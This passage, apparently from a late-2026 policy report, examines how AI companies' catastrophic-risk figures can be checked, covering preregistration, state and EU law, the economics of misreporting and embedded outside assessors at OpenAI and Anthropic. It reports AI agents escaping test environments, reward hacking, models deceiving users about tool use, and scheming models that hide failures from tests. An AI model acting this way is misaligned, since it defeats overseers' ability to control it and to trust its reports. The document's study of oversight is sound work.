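Experts also disagree too much for one person's objection to settle the matter. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of various hypothetical models. The experts all saw the same evidence and the same starting figure of 25% for a group without AI. Their answers still varied widely, and the researchers discarded those of two experts who had misunderstood the question. A better test of reviewers would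 involve showing many people a mix of genuine estimates and ones altered by different amounts, without warning them, and counting how many false estimates they caught and how many genuine ones they rejected.

### When no outcome will arrive

A bank's supervisor can compare forecasts with results on about 250 days a year, but a reviewer of catastrophe forecasts has almost no results to compare. Suppose one company puts the yearly risk at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A decade without a catastrophe is 90% likely if the first company is right and 99% likely if the second is, so it would do little to show which is right. By then, both companies will have replaced their models many times. Reviewers can't run a real-world test either, because nobody can let a model help real terrorists to see what happens.

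Reviewers can instead reduce the opportunities for tuning, for example by having the company fix its test plan before it sees any results, which researchers call preregistration. Larkfield's plan would state the number of attempts, the token limit, the treatment of refusals and the score that triggers stronger safeguards, and Larkfield would file a dated copy that it could not later alter. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists model choice, prompt wording, sampling settings and reporting as things researchers can vary, deliberately or not, until they get the result they want. A dated plan also lets honest teams prove that they chose their method before seeing the results.

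Social scientists already use preregistration, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes it as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The evaluation cards designed by Reuel and colleagues call for a public plan that predates the test and includes the rules for leaving tasks out. The STREAM standard covers whether a company registered in advance which results would have proved its conclusion wrong. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers still recommend it overall. Delay matters to a company that is testing a model shortly before release.

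Registering a weak test does not improve it. Larkfield could register one attempt and 2 million tokens, then report the same 22% while following the plan exactly. It could also run the test privately and write the plan afterwards. The main benefit of registration is that a reviewer can object to the settings before anyone has an interest in defending the score. If something unexpected happens, such as the model refusing a quarter of the tasks, Larkfield should be free to depart from the plan as long as it says so and reports the results with and without the change.

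An outside organisation can also hold the test tasks and keep them secret from Larkfield, so that Larkfield can't remove the ones its model does well on or choose how to mark them. Larkfield could still submit a weaker version of the model than the one it sells, so the tester has to confirm the version. The tasks may also stop being secret once they have passed through Larkfield's computers, so the tester needs a supply of new ones.

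Companies can also make predictions that outsiders can check within months. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The team used these rates as its forecast and, after the release, measured the rates in real conversations in the same way.

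Across several releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the team predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. The team had registered this comparison in advance, which would have made the result hard to leave out. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. It attributed most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use.

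The team froze its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but the forecasts used a method that the team had changed after the release. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the results did not influence the change. The method also works only for fairly common behaviour. The team set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 3 in 100,000 conversations, while a conversation that leads to a catastrophe might be one in billions.

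If a company's predictions of ordinary misbehaviour are regularly too low, a reviewer has a reason to raise the company's estimates of rarer harm, as planners do with railway costs. A good record is weaker evidence that the estimates for catastrophes are right. Cybercrime is closer than ordinary misbehaviour to the harms that matter most, and Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions about cybercrime uplift trials before the results come in. One of their risk models also predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI models master a particular hacking test. They expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice, but it would be harder to show that AI had caused it, because the models and the attacks are both changing quickly.

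Outsiders may be able to make some forecasts of their own. The OpenAI team repeated its method with a public collection of chats and got weaker but still informative predictions. An assessor with early access to a model could do the same, but would need the company's data on real conversations to check the predictions.

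## What does the law require of the figures, and what does a false one cost?

California can fine an AI company up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk. The European Commission can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. How often either fine could apply depends on what the company has to report and whether anyone checks it.

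A law can require a company to publish a framework, meaning its own rules for assessing and managing risk. It can also require the company to follow those rules, or to have someone independent verify the resulting figures. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, could write the weak settings behind its 22% score into its framework and meet the duties to publish and follow it without anyone checking whether 22% was a sensible measure of the danger.

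### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how they set capability thresholds and use third-party assessors. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part. A company that used no outsiders can comply by stating that. Smaller developers only have to publish a shorter report about each model.

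SB 53 requires developers to follow their safety frameworks but does not require audits. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Those audits would have assessed only whether developers complied with their own safety protocols.

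Late amendments weakened the bill in other ways, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Companies no longer have to publish assessments of models they use only internally, though the state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries. Companies can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. An investigator could later compare the originals with the published versions.

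New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and they have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish annual reports, but the law doesn't require an independent check of each company's figures. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

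Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. How much they improve the reliability of the figures will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether Larkfield followed its framework would approve the 22% figure.

California has since passed two laws on who does such checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These laws could make audits more trustworthy, but compulsory audits for the largest developers are still only a proposal.

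### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how. Companies that don't sign it must show another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

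Under the Code, a company sends the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a report on each model. The report contains the evaluation results, the reasons for going ahead, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The public may see only a summary, so the AI Office can receive much better evidence than readers of a system card.

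The Code also requires testing by independent external evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, describing external testing of very capable models as an obligation of the Act itself. The Act's text requires evaluation and adversarial testing but lets companies do some or all of this internally, so a company that has not signed the Code could probably dispute her reading.

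Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do an evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, but only when the company's information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. Most figures will therefore not get this kind of check.

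### Which false statements count?

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to its requests for information, or that breaks its other duties under the AI Act.

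These definitions would treat the four misleading figures from Larkfield's first test differently. Printing 37% when the team knows the rate is 57% is illegal under both laws. An honest error, such as counting crashed tasks as failures, is probably exempt in California if the company had reasonable checks, but the EU can fine a company for negligence alone. If Larkfield left its second test, with the biologist, out of an answer about its test results, the Commission could call the answer incomplete. California would have to argue that the published 38% was misleading without the other result.

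The tuned figure is the hardest to punish, because Larkfield made no false statement about it. The Code of Practice, however, has rules about the test as well as the statement. It requires companies to put in enough effort to match what realistic attackers could get from the model. An accurately reported 38% could therefore still break the rules if the test was too weak.

California's exemption could matter in a case like Anthropic's missing filters. If nobody at the company knew the filters were missing when it listed them in its February 2026 risk report, the statement was in good faith. A court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to list them without checking that they were on.

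### Regulators begin to ask

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. It asked the largest companies how they used external experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

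Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company with a duty to report still can't report a figure it doesn't have, and a fine for false reporting does little about this unless the company was negligent in not knowing.

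Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the companies defeat that argument in court, the AI Office will have less power to demand figures about unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

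On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls on its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

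California brought its claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the case could show whether general assurances about safety can cost a company as much as a false number in an official report.

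### When a false figure pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment. On that reasoning, misreporting pays if

G > p × d × F

where G is the gain, p is the chance of an inspection, d is the chance that the inspection detects the false figure, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue has a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Adding the promised safeguards would delay the release by a month and cost $100 million in profit. Reporting a false score below the threshold would avoid that cost. The table compares the expected penalty under a fixed fine of $1 million, as in California, and under the EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue.

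| Chance of inspection | Chance of detection if inspected | Expected cost, $1 million fine | Expected cost, 3% fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | $10,000 | $15 million |
| 20% | 25% | $50,000 | $75 million |
| 100% | 25% | $250,000 | $375 million |
| 100% | 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion |

With the fixed fine, misreporting is profitable in every row, even when the company is certain to be caught. The company takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Misreporting would still have been profitable under the $10 million maximum that California's legislators dropped. The expected turnover-based fine exceeds the gain when the overall chance of being caught is above one in fifteen, so misreporting is profitable in the first two rows but not in the last two.

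As the third row shows, a compulsory annual audit makes inspection certain, so even a mediocre auditor could be a serious deterrent if the fine is large. With a $1 million fine, the same audit adds only $200,000 to the expected cost in the second row. Illinois's audits, which raise the chance of inspection, and the EU's fines, which raise the penalty, would each work much better in combination.

None of this helps much against tuning. If a tuned figure isn't a violation, there is no penalty, however often inspectors visit. If it is a violation but nobody can prove it, the chance of detection is close to zero.

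The calculation leaves out several things that would change the result. Fines per violation can add up. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation. But a safety report is issued once, while the marketing reached thousands of patients and doctors, so a court might count only a few violations. The 3% fine is also a maximum, and the Commission has to consider how serious the offence was and keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, misreporting would again be profitable in the third row.

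Losing access to a market could cost more than any of these fines. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, three months without sales there would cost it $2.5 billion. It might also lose customers and staff, and if it is listed, investors can sue over false statements that affected the share price. These consequences are probably the main deterrent in California at present, but like the fines, they depend on someone discovering that a figure is false.

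California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking away profits is not enough on its own to deter misconduct when detection is unlikely. If a company has a 5% chance of being caught and having to repay $100 million in profits, it loses $5 million on average and keeps the other $95 million.

### California's November proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September asking a group of experts how to strengthen California's AI laws. Their recommendations, released on 18 November, include most of what SB 53 lacks. The state would set baseline standards itself, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted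 findings.

For self-reported figures, the state's standards might matter more than the extra inspections, because a company that must follow a prescribed test procedure has fewer settings to tune. Much would depend on how detailed the standards were. A rule that required only "thorough" testing would let the company choose the number of attempts, the token limit and how to treat refusals.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals, such as cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Contractors and former employees would get whistleblower protection, which could make detection more likely. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure is harder to manipulate than the results of a staff survey, though companies could disagree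 about which work counts as automated.

The state could also order an immediate shutdown, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, so an ordinary false figure would not lead to one. If legislators adopted everything else and left the fine at $1 million, the large company in the example would still gain more than the fine cost it.

The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

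### The White House Accord and Congress

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". In the deterrence formula, the penalty for breaking it is zero, apart from the damage to a company's reputation. A company that advertised its compliance and then broke its promise might still face a suit for misleading the public, like the one against OpenAI.

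Three serious arguments favour leaving the checks to the companies. First, a test written into law may be useless by the time the law takes effect. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, saturated most of Anthropic's tests for automated research. Second, there may be too few competent auditors, which is why California's legislators once planned to wait until 2030. These two arguments support flexible standards and a gradual start, but neither shows that a company's unchecked figures are reliable. Third, penalties can discourage a company from looking for problems. OpenAI's own count of more than 80 incidents is now part of a complaint against it, and another company might conclude that it is safer not to count. An exemption for problems that a company finds and reports promptly would reduce that risk.

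The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also replace varying state rules with national standards. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

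Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A false figure that concealed a smaller or less immediate danger would not trigger that report. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

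Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, is stricter about timing. It would require independent auditors to verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before the developer releases a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and her party won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump can veto any bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of new laws uncertain under divided government.

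*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

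## How are independent checks arranged, and who pays for them?

Most outside checks of AI companies' figures are still voluntary, on terms the company negotiates with the assessors. OpenAI accepts the need for such checks and describes outside assessors as protection against self-confirmation. The amount of protection depends on who sets the scope, what the assessors may see, whether the company can block or redact their report, who pays, and what happens after a bad finding. Good terms on one point can't make up for bad terms on another. For example, if assessors can read every file but need permission to publish, only the company may learn what they found.

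### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

Anthropic wrote its February 2026 risk report, and METR reviewed one section of it, criticising the staff survey. METR saw more than the public did. It also drew on material from an earlier review, in which it had seen a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public text.

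Anthropic had the right to veto publication but allowed the review to be published without redactions, even though METR had concluded that the evidence in the section was inadequate. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but the veto can still do harm. METR knew about it while writing, and readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published. If Anthropic had blocked this one, the public might never have learned that it existed.

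METR's review could not influence the decision to release Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had been on sale for about three months when METR published the review in May. METR promised a further review if Anthropic's corrections affected METR's opinion.

### Four companies and a silent exit

Eleven days later METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which gives the results of a pilot with different terms. The report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR a wide range of non-public information and access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

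The companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR more independence than it had under some earlier agreements, which required approval for its reports.

However, a company could withdraw for any reason before it approved its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. If eight companies joined such a pilot and the two with serious failures left, the report would describe six companies without serious failures, and readers could not tell that the true rate was one in four.

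Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also described a less formal pressure. Because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, it offered the silent exit, contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Careful editing would remove many such claims anyway, but flattering claims may not have been held to the same standard. METR disclosed all of this voluntarily and stands by its conclusions, but it warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

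### Promises in September, bargaining in October

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessors with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Amodei also said outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

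The same article cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new assessors. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that assessors could disclose major redactions.

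The companies worry that an embedded assessor could carry secrets to a rival. They have discussed having staff watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Thieves could also target the assessors. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

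Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information because the same fact can be both. If a new training method makes models improve twice as fast, a rival would like to copy it, and anyone assessing the risk needs to know about it.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Depending on the assessment, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's aim of letting assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

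| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets the priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
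| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

METR can decide what to look for in the largest reinforcement learning run, a period of training that rewards a model for some of its actions. Its assessment would miss the worst behaviour if that occurred in a smaller run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two organisations have a preliminary agreement on a wider assessment of monitoring, but still have to settle its scope.

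Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI. That work may still make the models safer, but it is weak evidence for outsiders who want to check OpenAI's claims.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect the conclusions.

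Information from staff has a stricter rule. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system stopped working for two weeks. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo can search the monitoring records for the gap. If it can't confirm the gap there, it can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

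The rule keeps misunderstandings out of a public report, since the engineer may have the dates or the cause wrong. But it also gives OpenAI the most control over information that only its staff can supply. Readers would find a refusal hard to interpret. If half of what staff tell Apollo is accurate, and OpenAI attests to 60% of the accurate statements and none of the others, about 71% of the statements it refuses to attest to would be mistaken, and the other 29% would be true statements kept from the public.

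OpenAI also pre-approves the employees Apollo can speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can ask to speak to more people, but a worried employee outside the approved group can't raise a concern with it in confidence.

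### Is this employee-level access?

The four assessors clearly have less access than ordinary OpenAI employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Ordinary employees can question their colleagues without such restrictions. thezvi also says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

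Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of the assessors' teams and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says its rules, developed with advice from the assessors, balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's September promise.

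Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed reject the terms. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and thezvi says the stated reason for their dismissal was improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. They see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mikita Balesni recalled assessors bargaining for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, without getting a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He thinks embedded assessment works only if assessors have an employee's access instead of a specific job.

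The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw the negotiations or earlier investigations from the inside. Readers don't have to rely on their account of the gap between the promise and the terms. Only OpenAI's later agreements can show whether it intends the pilot as a first step or a substitute.

The agreements still allow much more time for checks. According to Mother Jones, the three Hugging Face investigators initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse judges than human researchers. Three people for six days is 18 working days, whereas Apollo's six people could work about 500 days in total over four months.

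### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

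UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its power. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank inspectors represent a public authority that can order changes, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

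Anthropic gives other assessors less access than METR, which is the only one in the top of its three tiers. Assessors in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the bottom tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights after the review. It makes sense to find out whether an assessor can keep secrets before sharing more with it, but an assessor that hopes to reach a higher tier also has a reason to be lenient.

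The first embedded assessor Anthropic announced was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for such work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a wider interest in good relations with developers than a research charity does.

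### What a right to redact can remove

METR examined the pace of progress at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. This project was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. METR's report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

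In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress. Readers can see METR's conclusion that it saw no large obstacle for the next year, but not its reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justifies them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. As with other deletions, outsiders can't tell whether the safety reason or the commercial one was decisive.

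METR's conclusion is still stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the hidden evidence was apparently strong enough to change their minds. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that the automated-research threshold had been met, but there is no evidence that the report prompted the declaration.

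| | METR's review of the February report | METR's four-company pilot | Apollo at OpenAI | METR embedded at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section | Agents used inside the companies | Four agreed claims | Risks, incidents and practices |
| Access | Extra documents and answers | Best internal models and non-public information | Selected models, records and staff | Roughly that of a risk assessment employee |
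| Company's power over publication | Veto | Redaction and silent withdrawal | Redaction; attestation of what staff say | Narrow redactions, open to public challenge |

In all four arrangements, the company decides what to do about a bad finding. An embedded assessor at least works early enough for a finding to affect a release, whereas METR's review in May came too late to do so.

### Checking a claim, and how far to trust the check

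OpenAI and Apollo agreed that Apollo would test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A precise claim is useful because evidence can refute it. For example, one log entry could disprove "every contractor conversation in May passed through the filter", while a vague claim like "our filters are strong" is difficult to test.

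The weakness of this design is that nobody checks claims missing from the list. If Anthropic had asked an assessor in February 2026 to verify a claim about filters on customers' conversations, the assessor could have confirmed it without looking at the contractors' platforms. Assessors therefore need some freedom to add claims or to report that an important one is missing.

In *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research also proposes training-run assessments, in which outsiders study the later stages of training as well as the finished model. They would look at checkpoints, practice tasks, rewards and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing the finished model is not enough to detect scheming, where a model hides its real aims. For example, one in fifty training tasks might accidentally reward a model for concealing a failure. If the model also learns to recognise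 tests, it may behave perfectly in all of them, but the training records would still contain the faulty rewards.

Independent checks require skilled people with no stake in the result. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from assessing that company, and says it does not accept work that would misrepresent its results. Such rules address an individual's investments more easily than an organisation's interest in being asked to do more assessments.

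*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence a check deserves. Level 1 is a time-limited system audit in which assessors still take much of the company's information on trust. At each higher level, assessors look further into the organisation and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, verification is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the assessors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

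The scale measures confidence in the assessment, not the safety of the model, so a level 4 audit could find with great confidence that a model is dangerous. Most readers see only the verdict, and publishing the level would help them judge how easily a dishonest company could have produced it. OpenAI's terms fall far short of level 4 because they would let a company that wanted to mislead Apollo leave the best-informed employees off the approved list.

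Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute for AI auditing that launched with the paper. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of a technical method that gives assessors access while keeping their test questions private. Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The company therefore can't train a model on the questions or adjust its safeguards to fit them.

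### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these designs settles who should choose and pay the assessor. The best evidence on that question comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report an experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution and sent in the report.

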